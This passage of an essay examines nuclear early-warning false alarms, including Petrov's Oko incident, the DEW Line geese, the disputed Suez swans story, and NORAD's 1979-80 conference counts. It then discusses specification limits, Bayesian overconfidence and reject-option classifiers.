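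The lack of confirmation from ground radar was the weakest of Petrov's reasons, at least when he had to decide. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) mentions that radar would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. According to published warning times, satellites could give about 30 minutes' notice of a missile from the United States and Soviet radars 10 to 15, so the missiles would have come into radar view roughly 15 to 20 minutes after launch. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, a note printed with Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001). At that point the radars would have shown nothing whether the attack was real or not. The lack of radar detections became evidence only later, and Petrov could relax only when the supposed missiles failed to arrive.

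Chatham House reports that the console rated the warning at the highest level of reliability. Thule's computer had likewise given the moon its top rating. The rating made Petrov more suspicious, but only because he knew how it worked and thought the system was technically incapable of that much certainty.

The same case study says that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and that their readings matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with a reflection visible from one particular position. In the full constellation, each satellite followed about 160 minutes behind the one in front, so its neighbours would have viewed the clouds from quite different angles. The investigation seems to have implicated only Cosmos 1382. If the other readings did match, either the explanation is incomplete or the computers were not treating the satellites as independent sources.

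Petrov later put the odds at 50/50, so his reasons had not settled whether the attack was real. The best defence of his decision is that the other possible mistake could have been worse. If he had called a real attack false, the radars would probably have exposed the mistake with 10 to 15 minutes left, and the leadership would have lost at least half its warning time. If he had confirmed a false attack, the leadership might have launched missiles that nobody could recall.

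Stanislav Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Thirty years later, he still believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. He may have been right, but his opinion of his colleagues is poor evidence. Experiments are a better way to find out how people handle such warnings.

### What he told his superiors

Most of the story comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, and writers have drawn different versions from them. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on, and Sweeney that he decided not to notify his superiors. Chatham House says that he contacted them and said the alarm was false. Forden and colleagues thought the computers might already have forwarded the alert to the General Staff, since Petrov seemed to recall calls from there asking for information. The note in the 2001 reprint states as fact that the alert had gone there automatically.

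These versions are easier to reconcile if the data and the judgement were passed up separately. The computers may have sent the launch reports up automatically, leaving Petrov to say whether anyone should believe them. If so, he could not have kept the alarm secret, but he could decline to confirm it. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* supports something like this. It says that launch data from Oko went to the command post of the wider warning system, which issued no false warning to the people it was supposed to alert. The list therefore treats the incident as a misfire of one subsystem rather than, strictly speaking, a false alarm of the whole system. Podvig similarly says that Oko "almost generated a serious false alarm".

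How near the Soviet Union came to launching depends on which version is right. Forden counts the incident among those in which one side came close. Petrov reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted Andropov. Several people would have had to accept five missiles as the start of a war. Sweeney makes the process sound shorter by describing Petrov's job as alerting his superiors "for an immediate nuclear counter strike". The alarm was dangerous and came in a bad year, but there is little evidence that anyone above Petrov prepared to launch.

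Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then questioned him repeatedly and reprimanded him over errors in the logbook. He thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat, because rewarding him would have meant blaming the eminent scientists who had built the system.

### If there had been hundreds

Under this explanation, each of the five false launch reports came from a patch of cloud at a suitable angle, so a different sky might have produced one report or a great many. Forden suggests that if the system had reported hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake.

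If the system had reported hundreds of missiles, Petrov would certainly have lost his main reason for doubting the warning. Such a report would have matched the attack that he and the system were expecting. It might also have met the condition in Soviet doctrine, since Russian experts told Forden and colleagues that launching under attack required the detection of a massive American strike. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) explains why such a false warning is hard to catch. When a component breaks or somebody tries to launch without authority, events usually unfold differently than in a real attack, so engineers can build in a block. With a false warning, everybody from the operator to the leader follows the same steps as in a real attack. Podvig adds that leaders might abandon a political decision not to launch on warning if they received a report of a large-scale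 attack.

There are reasons to think the Soviet Union would still have held back. Forden himself suggests that commanders may not have wanted to start a war on data from a new and unique system. Chatham House believes Soviet policy at the time was to launch under attack, meaning after firmer evidence than a first warning, and estimates that this left 8 to 15 minutes for checks. The radars could have exposed the false alarm in roughly that time by detecting nothing. The outcome would have depended on whether frightened leaders, looking at hundreds of missiles on a display, were willing to spend half their warning time waiting for the radars. The published accounts include no document that settles this, so Forden's "might" seems about right.

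### Software and a second angle

Programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, and engineers changed some of the hardware. Forden and colleagues add that Russia then built up a large record of natural phenomena to use in designing later systems. None of these accounts explains how the new filter distinguishes a glint from a missile, or how well it would detect a real missile rising through the same glare.

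The other repair was to watch the missile fields from a second angle. In May 1984 Cosmos 1546 reached a geostationary position above the equator at 24 degrees west, over the Atlantic, and began to support the satellites in elliptical orbits. The Soviet Union had planned a geostationary system before the alarm. According to Podvig's papers, the 1973 decision had already approved one, and in 1981 the Soviet Union registered this position, with operations due to start in 1982. Forden says that the Soviet Union apparently launched its geostationary fleet simply to get the second angle, but these dates make that unlikely to be the complete explanation. The alarm may have hurried the launch or given it a new purpose.

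The second angle undoubtedly helped. Forden and colleagues go further and write that at least one of the two views would certainly be free of reflections at any instant. Podvig is more cautious, and notes that the geostationary satellite is vulnerable to direct sunlight and to reflections off clouds. It was the same model as the others and also viewed the missile fields at a glancing angle. It lies almost due east of Montana, and near the equinox the sun sets almost due west, so around sunset the clouds can reflect sunlight toward it. The second view gives protection because the two satellites are vulnerable at different times, and that protection disappears if either one is out of service. No satellite was working at the geostationary position from December 1986 to December 1987.

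A second infrared satellite also does not provide what the Americans call dual phenomenology, because it measures the same kind of light. The Soviet system's check based on different physics was its radar network, which the Soviet Union never finished.

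## Birds, a research rocket and falling debris: other cases and official counts

Besides the Greenland moon and Petrov's clouds, lists of nuclear near-misses usually include geese over the Arctic, swans over Turkey, a solar storm in 1967 and a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. The evidence for these cases is very uneven. An engineer who helped design the Arctic radars has described the trouble with birds, but an archival study of the crisis in which the swans supposedly appeared doesn't mention them. The stories also don't show how often harmless events reached the people who had to judge them. Official American counts, which cover 18 months in 1979 and 1980, are a better guide.

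### Geese on two radar lines

In the late 1950s two new lines of radar stations across northern Canada began watching for Soviet bombers, and birds caused trouble on both.

The Mid-Canada Line had 90 unmanned stations along the 55th parallel. Each transmitter pointed at a receiver tens of kilometres away, and anything that flew between them disturbed the signal. The system needed little power and responded strongly even to small objects. But it could not measure distance, so a flock of birds near one of the towers could mask an aircraft farther along the beam.

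Canadian engineers had tested the idea in 1953 and 1954 with real aircraft, from a light Auster to a Comet jet airliner, at heights from about 100 to 40,000 feet. Because they ran the trials only in summer, they missed the migrating waterfowl that swamped the line every spring and autumn once it was running. This explanation comes from later histories of radar, not from the trial reports, but it is plausible because American engineers expected the same problem. Fletcher (1989), in *Military Radar Defence Lines of Northern North America*, attributes the line's closure in 1964 and 1965 to faster jets, which had made the extra warning time too short to justify the cost, so the birds were probably not the reason it closed.

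The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, farther north, opened in 1957. One reason for building it was a false alarm in 1952. The first report took 90 minutes to reach the people in charge, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dew Line*. The line's rotating radars were about 100 nautical miles apart, and 60 "Flutter" radars covered the low-altitude gaps between them.

Naka and Ward (2000), in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*, give an insider's account, since Naka developed the line's automatic alarm. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined the Canadian design and thought it would detect too many low-flying birds. The reason lies in the Doppler shift. For an object that crosses the line between two stations at right angles, the shift is

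$$f = \frac{v\,y}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{r_1}+\frac{1}{r_2}\right)$$

where $v$ is its speed, $y$ its distance from the line, $\lambda$ the wavelength, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ its distances from the two stations. On the line itself $y$ is zero, so a goose and a bomber both give a shift of zero. Five miles to one side of the middle of a 30-mile link, at 400 megahertz, a bomber at 400 miles an hour gives about 150 hertz and a goose at 40 gives about 15. The Lincoln engineers therefore aimed the antennas to one side of the line and added a filter that blocked low frequencies.

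The designers knew about the birds and changed the design because of them, but Naka and Ward still report many false alarms from birds and bush pilots flying through the beams. The Flutter radars lasted only a few years. The filter was meant to ignore anything slower than about 125 miles an hour, which let through light aircraft, including those that carried crews and supplies between the stations. Birds also gathered near the warm diesel generators, close enough for their echoes to overwhelm the filter.

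A higher cut-off would have excluded more light aircraft, but also more real intruders. According to a 1957 document that Fletcher cites, aircraft were already going undetected, especially if they flew low, slowly or along the line. An aircraft flying parallel to the line would be hard to detect because it changes the total signal path very little and so produces only a small Doppler shift.

The designers could calculate some kinds of false alarm much better than others. They wanted the automatic alarm on the rotating radars to ring falsely once a day. With 100 directions, six distance bands and two rotations a minute, each radar made

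$$100 \times 6 \times 2 \times 60 \times 24 = 1{,}728{,}000$$

decisions a day, so the chance of error in each had to be about 6 in 10 million. But Naka and Ward point out that this calculation covers only electrical noise in the receiver. Echoes from the ground, the sea, rain and the aurora were extra. Engineers knew the statistics of receiver noise and could set a threshold from them, but they had no such formula for geese.

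The false alarms changed how people worked. Fletcher quotes a 1958 report that some observers were "cancelling the alarm without even inspecting the scope for target presence." Sam Lightman, a technician who maintained the Doppler equipment in the early 1960s, is blunter in Notes from your Historian's *Trigger for Atomic Holocaust* (1997), a piece by a Parks Canada historian: "We either got nothing or we got geese." He added that the system never detected aircraft, which is hard to square with Naka and Ward's bush pilots, but he was recalling his own experience some 30 years later. (The piece calls the equipment the "McGill Fence", which was the Canadian design. Naka and Ward are the better authority on this, and they describe a different one.)

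Crews also turned off the automatic alarm on the rotating radars. Naka and Ward think the early crews had trouble tuning the equipment. Notes from your Historian reports that technicians at one Yukon station in the 1980s usually kept the alarm off because its sensitivity varied too much and ground echoes often triggered it. Without the alarm, people had to watch a nearly empty screen, and people are bad at this. In a Lincoln Laboratory test, observers were missing 40 per cent of signals after 20 minutes.

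The evidence that geese set off DEW Line alarms is therefore good, but the popular version of the story goes further. Marshall and Toma (2012), in *The close calls*, a post on the website of an American arms-control group, write that a flock of Canadian geese activated the line in the 1950s and was mistaken for a Soviet bomber attack. They give no exact date, station or document. Something like this may have happened, but the documented danger was that observers had become so used to false alarms that they might have dismissed real bombers.

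### Swans over Turkey

In November 1956, Britain, France and Israel were fighting Egypt over the Suez Canal, and Soviet troops were crushing the Hungarian uprising. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, NORAD almost triggered nuclear strikes under a NATO plan that month after misinterpreting a flock of swans, the emergency landing of a British bomber, a routine Soviet naval exercise and an air escort for the Syrian president.

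NORAD cannot have done this, since the Government of Canada's *The Golden Years (1950-1964)* dates its creation to 1958. Even after that, its job was to defend North America, so a radar contact over Turkey would not normally have been its responsibility. The story has other problems even if the name of the command is corrected.

Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, uses declassified intelligence and military messages to reconstruct what nuclear forces did during the crisis. He never mentions swans. The British aircraft in his account is a Canberra on a reconnaissance flight, which Syrian fighters shot down. The naval part of the story has some basis, because the head of the CIA said the Soviet Union was ready to make a show of force with ships from the Black Sea. But Turkey later denied that Moscow had asked to send ships through the Dardanelles.

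The American response does not look like the start of a nuclear strike either. On 6 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to be especially vigilant, but added that this was not a general alert. President Eisenhower approved 12 of the 13 readiness measures they proposed, refusing only to send Strategic Air Command's tankers to forward bases. Tension rose again later that month, but Maloney attributes this to real events, including Soviet bomber flights over the Arctic and a large nuclear test.

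The swan case is the weakest of the cases. Maloney doesn't mention swans, but that doesn't prove there were none. Censors have blacked out part of the president's intelligence bulletin for 7 November, some messages remain secret, and officers in Turkey might have dealt with a strange radar contact themselves. The Canadian geese show that a flock can set off a radar. But if swans had helped bring NATO close to nuclear war, the records of the nuclear forces would probably contain some trace of it.

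### A solar storm and an announced rocket

In May 1967 the sun jammed American warning radars. Commanders could have blamed the Soviet Union for the jamming and taken it as the start of an attack, although the radars, unlike the one at Thule, showed no false missiles. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *In 1967, a solar storm almost triggered World War 3. What?*, solar forecasters at NORAD "intervened in time to stop the launch" by identifying solar flares as the cause.

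The physical part of this account is credible. The sun's radio noise also caused Soviet radar warnings in 1980 and 1982. How close the storm came to starting a war is much less certain. "The launch" could mean launching bombers, which commanders can recall, and that would be far short of the world war in the headline.

The forecasters could help because they had separate information about the sun. Research branches of the US military had monitored solar activity since the 1950s, according to the Christian Science Monitor. In 1967 this information reached the people who needed it in time, whereas the Navy's knowledge of moon echoes had gone unused at Thule.

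In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket to study the northern lights, and the Russian warning system treated it as a possible missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice seems never to have reached the officers watching the radar.

In Marshall and Toma's dramatic version, aides wake President Boris Yeltsin in the middle of the night to tell him that the United States has launched a nuclear missile, and he resists his commanders' recommendation to retaliate. They blame "an error" without saying what it was, and cite no source for the recommendation. The rocket launch and the Russian alarm are well established, but their account of the commanders' advice needs a better source.

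The rocket case is not a clear example of an unspecified benign input, because the radar correctly detected a climbing rocket and governments already had a procedure for harmless rockets, which was to announce their launches. Better software might have estimated the rocket's path and number of stages, but it could not have identified the payload, so the officers would still have needed the launch notice. A novelty score would not have helped much either, because the input closely resembled what the system was built to find.

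### Eighteen months of American warnings

The official counts give a very different impression from accounts of individual incidents. Hart and Goldwater list how many times NORAD and the other command posts held each kind of conference from January 1979 to June 1980 (547 days). The rates below are calculated from their totals.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Whole period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
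| Missile display, routine | 1,544 (4.2 a day) | 2,159 (11.9 a day) | 3,703 (6.8 a day) |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 (one every 4.7 days) | 69 (one every 2.6 days) | 147 (one every 3.7 days) |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About twice a week, officers had to decide whether something their sensors had detected might threaten North America, but most people have never heard of any of these cases.

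The figure of 3,703 routine conferences is at best an upper limit on the number of harmless natural events in that group, and the true number could be far lower. Hart and Goldwater say that all of these conferences followed either the detection of some physical phenomenon or a change in the sensors' position or settings. They define the routine group as events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches, so it may well include ordinary test launches as well as natural sources of infrared, such as sunlight on clouds. They do not break either total down by cause.

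The count also depends on procedure. The daily rate of routine conferences nearly tripled between 1979 and the first half of 1980, and the rate for possible threats rose by about three-quarters. Hart and Goldwater give no reason. Nature is unlikely to have produced nearly three times as many odd signals from one year to the next. Operators may have adjusted the sensors more often, or become more willing to call a conference after the scare of November 1979.

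It is also doubtful how many of these events count as unspecified. When a phenomenon caused a conference every few hours, the people on duty were no longer surprised by it and had a routine that mostly worked, even if the software still could not reject it.

The causes are known only for the four threat assessment conferences:

- On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body in low orbit that was close to re-entry, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact.
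- On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data got into NORAD's live system.
- On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. One of them produced an unusual "threat fan", apparently the area in which it might land.
- On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip produced false missile counts.

Only the Mount Hebo alarm came from a harmless natural or orbital event. Two of the others were computer incidents, and the fourth came from real missiles that were not part of an attack. One case in 18 months is not enough to estimate how often such alarms occur, and Hart and Goldwater give no comparable figures for other years or for the Soviet Union.

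(The second rung is also an imperfect measure of how serious an incident was. On 6 June 1980 the faulty chip sent bomber crews to start their engines again, but that alarm isn't among the four.)

### The falling rocket at Mount Hebo

The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* gives a similar account of the same event, in which the radar registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile. The case is well attested, but neither account explains how the radar's program made the mistake.

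At Thule, officers had doubted the alarm partly because the computer found no impact point. At Mount Hebo the computer did find one, which is reasonable for an object about to fall out of orbit. The check that had helped officers rule out an attack at Thule, where the radar had detected the moon, therefore made the alarm at Mount Hebo harder to dismiss.

Speed might have been a better clue. An object in its last orbits travels at about 7.8 km a second, while a missile with a range of 2,500 km needs a speed of only about 4.5 km a second when its motor burns out. A reasonably accurate measurement should therefore have distinguished the two. Longer-range missiles are harder to distinguish because their speeds are closer to orbital speed.

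Another defence is a catalogue of everything known to be in orbit, so that the computer can recognise a satellite passing on schedule. It works worst for an object near re-entry. As the object descends, air drag grows quickly and changes its path from one orbit to the next, so its catalogue entry goes out of date just when the object starts to look like an incoming missile.

Orbiting debris was a known problem by then, as engineers had modified the radars in Greenland and Alaska 18 years earlier to deal with satellites. As with the geese and the Soviet clouds, knowing about the type of object did not prevent a false alarm.

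### How the conferences passed a decision on

The conferences worked as a system of deferral, in which the satellites and radars never made the final decision and each step brought in more authority and information. Of the 3,850 missile display conferences, 147 (3.8 per cent) concerned possible threats. Hart and Goldwater do not say whether all four threat assessment conferences grew out of those 147, but if they did, fewer than 3 per cent of the 147 went further.

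Deferring becomes more disruptive at each step. A missile display conference mainly takes up the time of officers already on duty. A threat assessment conference is also meant to start protecting the forces, so it can put aircraft in the air before anyone knows whether the threat is real. Commanders accept this disruption because waiting could be worse, particularly with submarine-launched missiles, which might arrive within minutes.

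The officers could check data directly from only some of the sensors. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine missiles, sent their data to all four command posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. In June 1980 the direct data had shown that the missile counts were false. If a false alarm had come from one of the Greenland radars, the other three posts would have had only NORAD's interpretation.

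Dual phenomenology adds a second source of evidence, but it takes time. In a real attack, the satellites would detect the launches first. Pave Paws would pick up any submarine missiles within minutes, and the Greenland-type radars would pick up the longer-range missiles several minutes after that. A false alarm from a radar is therefore easier to expose than one from a satellite. Officers can immediately check a radar report against the satellite data, which should already show the launch. To check a satellite report, they have to wait for the radars, which was Petrov's difficulty.

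The Mount Hebo alert was the easier kind, but it still led to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater don't say whether the satellites had been checked by then. Officers may have preferred to escalate before checking because a submarine missile seemed to be on its way.

A rough calculation shows how much a second sensor can help. Suppose that satellites caused all 147 of the possible-threat conferences, that a radar produced one false alarm like Mount Hebo's in the same 547 days, and that the two kinds of alarm are unrelated. The expected rate at which a radar alarm would follow a satellite alarm within 30 minutes by chance is

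$$\frac{147}{547} \times \frac{1}{547} \times \frac{1}{48} \approx 0.00001 \text{ per day}$$

or about once in 270 years. (The last factor is 30 minutes as a fraction of a day.) The inputs are guesses, but even if the result is ten times too long, the protection is considerable. If the two sensors also have to agree on the place, coincidences become rarer still.

The calculation fails when one event affects both sensors. Sunlit clouds do not reflect radar like a missile, and the moon does not look like a rocket motor to a heat sensor. But a research rocket or a missile fired in a training exercise gives off heat and reflects radio waves, so a second sensor confirms only that the rocket is real. To judge whether it is an attack, officers need its path, a launch notice or some knowledge of what the other side is doing.

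Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the people who judged a warning should be separate from those who would respond to it. They recommended keeping the two groups apart, as everyone they consulted had favored, because the two jobs involve different considerations at a time of great pressure. But they noted that there had been little or no formal study of the question.

They also had a worry that the DEW Line's observers would have recognised. The controllers had dealt well with the false data of June 1980, but they might not have coped with a real attack that began with stray data. The counts can't be used to test this, because no attack came.

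### What the famous cases leave out

People remember a false alarm if it frightened somebody important or has a memorable detail, such as the moon or a flock of swans. If a duty officer recognises the signal and ends the conference, the alarm is usually forgotten. If the software rejects a glint before anyone sees it, the event isn't counted in the 3,703.

Marshall and Toma's list, for example, includes the two computer incidents from the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied but leaves out Mount Hebo and the Kuril launches, although all four reached the same level. A reader of the list could easily conclude that computers were the only problem.

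Famous cases make false alarms look rarer than they were, since the system was handling a possible threat about twice a week. They also make a typical false alarm look much more dangerous than it was, since nearly all of them ended at the first step. But the frequency of false alarms and their usual outcome are poor guides to the worst case, because a system can handle thousands of ordinary events well and still fail on an unusual one during a crisis.

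According to the National Security Archive, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that he was relying on "human safeguards" to contain them.

Even the official records depended partly on which events had caused alarm. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of how often computer or communications faults sent out false information. When Hart and Goldwater asked, its spokesmen could only estimate that such faults might do so two or three times a year.

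## Why a specification cannot list everything, and when a machine can notice

The designers of the DEW Line knew about geese, and the designers of Oko knew about sunlight on clouds. Both groups took precautions, but both systems still raised false alarms. More careful specifications might have prevented some of these alarms, but could any specification prevent them all?

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a Budapest symposium on unintentional nuclear war, begins with the Thule alarm and asks whether it would have helped to prove mathematically that the warning program was correct. Smith concludes that it would not, for a reason that applies to any program.

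### What a proof of correctness proves

Before people write a program, they must decide which features of the world matter to it. Smith calls the result a model. A traffic light, for example, may rely on metal detectors under the road, because its designers modelled traffic as cars. A bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector, so the cyclist waits. Every model leaves things out, since one that included everything would be too complicated to use. But the traffic light still controls all the traffic at the real junction, including the bicycles its model left out.

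A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Programmers write the program and the specification in terms of the same model, so anything missing from the model is missing from both, and the proof succeeds anyway. Smith thought "relative consistency" would be a more honest name than "correctness". He saw no reason to think that the problem with the moon would have emerged even if the engineers at Thule had written a formal specification and proved that their program met it.

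Even a very simple specification can omit something obvious. Smith imagines asking for a program that takes a number $C$ and finds two numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A \times B = C$. For 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This provably satisfies the specification, but the customer wanted 2 and 7. If the customer then rules out 1 as an answer, the program can return −1 and −14. Physical objects are even harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might state its temperature, power and price, but nobody thinks to add that it must not throw things across the kitchen. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 lacked.

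Smith objects to simulations for the same reason, because engineers build them from the same kind of model. In his view, people trust most programs because those programs have run for a long time in their real setting, where they could fail and be repaired. A missile warning system gets plenty of real use with harmless inputs, but none with a nuclear attack.

He thought people have the same problem, because human reasoning also relies on partial models. He expected designers to always miss some inputs, writing that "there will always be another moon-rise," and his practical suggestion was to slow weapons systems down.

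### Ladkin's reply

In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objected that Smith had claimed too much, arguing that some programs do not rely on a stand-in for the world. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers deals with the numbers themselves, and mathematics determines the right answer.

A description can leave things out without distorting anything. Smith wrote that abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, but Ladkin answers that "my jacket is red" is just as true if he doesn't mention the pockets.

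He takes another objection from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If designers knew the world only through models, they could not check whether a model resembled the world. They can check, at least sometimes, so they must have some direct access to the world. In those cases they could describe it directly in the specification.

Ladkin also deals with broken hardware by writing the requirement as "either the hardware has failed or the system does X". If the programmers have proved their part and X still doesn't happen, the customer should call a hardware engineer. (This answers much of a broader claim by the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that program verification is impossible in principle because programs run on physical machines. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, finds it hard to understand why a trained logician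 would say this.) But Ladkin knows of no similar way to handle requirements that fail to capture what the users want. He concedes that nobody may be able to establish precisely whether the requirements for a missile warning system capture what its users want.

The two largely agree on warning systems. Ladkin has the stronger general argument, because one mathematical program is enough to refute a claim about all programs. His other objections are less helpful in the moon case. "A strong echo has appeared above the horizon" was a true description, even if it left things out. The error was inferring a missile from the echo, which is safe only if nothing else produces such an echo. The designers also had direct access to the moon. They could have checked any object they thought of, but they couldn't know whether they had thought of them all.

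Smith is too pessimistic in one respect, though, because a specification does not have to list harmless objects if it describes the threat tightly enough. A program that raised the alarm only for objects approaching at several kilometres a second would have rejected the moon, even if its designers had never heard of lunar echoes. A proof that the program applied that test would have been useful. The approach fails when a harmless object meets every condition, as the Norwegian research rocket might have done, and each extra condition increases the chance of missing an unusual attack.

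Later writers on software safety have mostly agreed with Smith about requirements. The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." In *Correctness by Construction*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, the software engineer Michael Jackson credits Smith with explaining why the physical world is hard to model formally. He thinks engineers need a discipline of modelling more than a theory of it.

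### Learning from data instead

A learned model may seem to avoid Smith's argument, because nobody has to write down what a cloud or a goose looks like. Engineers collect and label recordings, and the training procedure finds the differences between them. This is an advantage because recordings can include things the engineers never thought of. For example, a few months of recordings from Thule would probably have included the moon.

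Rare phenomena are another matter. If something has a probability $p$ of appearing on any one day, independently of other days, the chance that $n$ days of recordings include it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A year of recordings is almost certain to include something that appears one day in 30. If it appears only one day in 1,000, the chance is about 31 per cent, and ten years of recordings are needed to raise that to 97 per cent. Even then, the recordings might contain only one example, which somebody has to notice and label correctly.

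The omissions therefore now occur in the choice of data. Somebody decides which sites, seasons and sensor settings to record and which labels to use, and as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, no training set has an example of every imaginable situation. Nobody has recorded a nuclear attack, so engineers who work on missile warning also have to represent the threat with test launches and simulations. For their data on threats, they still depend on a partial model of the kind Smith described.

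Training on data changes which omissions are likely. Designers forget some inputs when they write a list, whereas the inputs missing from a data set are those that were rare or occurred where no data was collected, which is a reason to use both.

### How a closed list creates false certainty

A missing cause can make a system badly overconfident. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative.

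Suppose the designers list two explanations for a certain signal, an attack and electrical noise. On any given day an attack has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000, and it would produce the signal half the time. Noise is always present and produces the signal once in a billion days. If the signal appears, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{10^{-5} \times 0.5}{10^{-5} \times 0.5 + 10^{-9}} \approx 99.98\%$$

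Now add a cause that nobody listed, such as an unusual reflection. It occurs on one day in 1,000 and produces the signal one time in ten:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{10^{-5} \times 0.5}{10^{-5} \times 0.5 + 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 0.1} \approx 4.8\%$$

Both calculations use the same signal, sensor and danger of attack. The 99.98 per cent measured only how much better an attack explained the signal than noise did.

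Better engineering can make the false certainty worse. If a quieter receiver cuts the noise to one false signal in a trillion days, the probability of an attack calculated from the closed list is 99.99998 per cent, while the probability calculated with the reflection included stays at 4.8 per cent.

Repeated signals have a similar effect. If the program assumes that noise at one moment is independent of noise at the next, a second detection practically rules out noise. But clouds that have produced one flash may well produce another. If they are as likely to produce a second flash as a real attack is to produce a second signal, the second detection leaves the probability of attack at 4.8 per cent. Something like this may explain why Thule and Oko gave harmless signals their highest ratings, although the published accounts don't include either system's formula.

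A second sensor that relies on different physics does much better. Suppose a radar confirms a real attack nine times in ten but registers the reflection as a missile only one time in 1,000. If the radar confirms the signal, the probability of attack rises from 4.8 to about 98 per cent, and this time the figure takes the reflection into account. The radar helps even if the designers never thought of the reflection, as long as inputs that cause a false alarm in the first sensor rarely cause one in the second.

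The designers could also add a line to their list for "anything else", but they would have to choose numbers for it. A rough method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as the fraction of past events whose kind has occurred only once. The four American threat assessment conferences of 1979 and early 1980 had four different causes, so the estimated chance that the next one would have a new cause is 100%. Four events are far too few to take that literally, but they don't support giving "anything else" a weight near zero.

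### When deferring costs less than answering

A system that can defer needs a rule for when to do so. *Classification with Reject Option* traces the standard rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out how the error rate falls as the system defers on more inputs.

The rule itself takes only a few lines to derive. Let $p$ be the probability that the signal shows an attack, $M$ the cost of missing an attack, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $D$ the cost of deferring. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected costs are then:

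- $(1-p)F$ for answering "threat"
- $pM$ for answering "no threat"
- $D$ for deferring

Deferring is the cheapest choice when $D$ is below both of the other costs, which means when

$$\frac{D}{M} < p < 1 - \frac{D}{F}$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which either error has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.2, so the system defers when the probability $p$ that an input belongs to a given class is between 20 and 80 per cent. The system does not need to know $p$ exactly, because any value above 80 per cent, such as 88 or 96, leads to the same answer.

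In threat detection the two errors rarely cost the same. The table shows how the zone of deferral moves.

| Cost of a missed attack | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of deferring | Defer when $p$ is between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% and 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% and 80% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 20% and 99.8% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% and 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | never |

If missing an attack would be very harmful, even a small chance of one makes "no threat" a bad answer, so the lower limit falls. Similarly, the upper limit rises if a false alarm would be very harmful. In the last row, deferring is more than half as bad as an error, and the zone between the limits disappears. Something similar happens in missile warning as time runs out, because each minute spent checking leaves less time to respond.

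### Why an unfamiliar input needs a different test

Chow's rule is only as good as the probability it uses. Suppose either error carries a loss of 1,000 and deferring carries a loss of 1, so the system should defer when $p$ is between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent. With the closed list above, $p$ is 99.98 per cent, so the system answers "threat", with an expected loss of 0.2. Including the unlisted reflection in the calculation raises the expected loss of that answer to about 952, compared with 1 for deferring.

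The designers could make the system defer by raising the penalty for a false alarm to 10,000, which would move the upper limit to 99.99 per cent. But with the quieter receiver, the closed-list probability would exceed that limit too, because a higher penalty hides the error in the probability without correcting it.

Ambiguity and novelty are both grounds for abstaining, but they need different tests. Chow's rule catches ambiguous inputs because the known causes explain them about equally well. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, more training data may not resolve ambiguity, because the measurements may not determine the answer. When an input is novel, the probabilities the system computes for its known labels may show no sign of a problem.

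A rejector that uses the classifier's output can catch ambiguous inputs, but its reliability depends on how accurate the classifier's confidence scores are. To catch novel inputs, engineers can put a separate filter in front of the classifier that compares each input with the training data.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that the best rule combines both tests. For each input $x$ it computes a score

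$$s(x) = r(x) + w\,g(x), \qquad g(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. Here $r$ is the expected cost of the classifier's answer if the input comes from a familiar source. The ratio $g$ compares how readily unfamiliar and familiar sources produce such an input. The weight $w$ depends on how costly it is to accept an unfamiliar input and on how many familiar ones the system has to accept. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) reaches a similar rule, with pure ambiguity rejection and pure novelty rejection as special cases.

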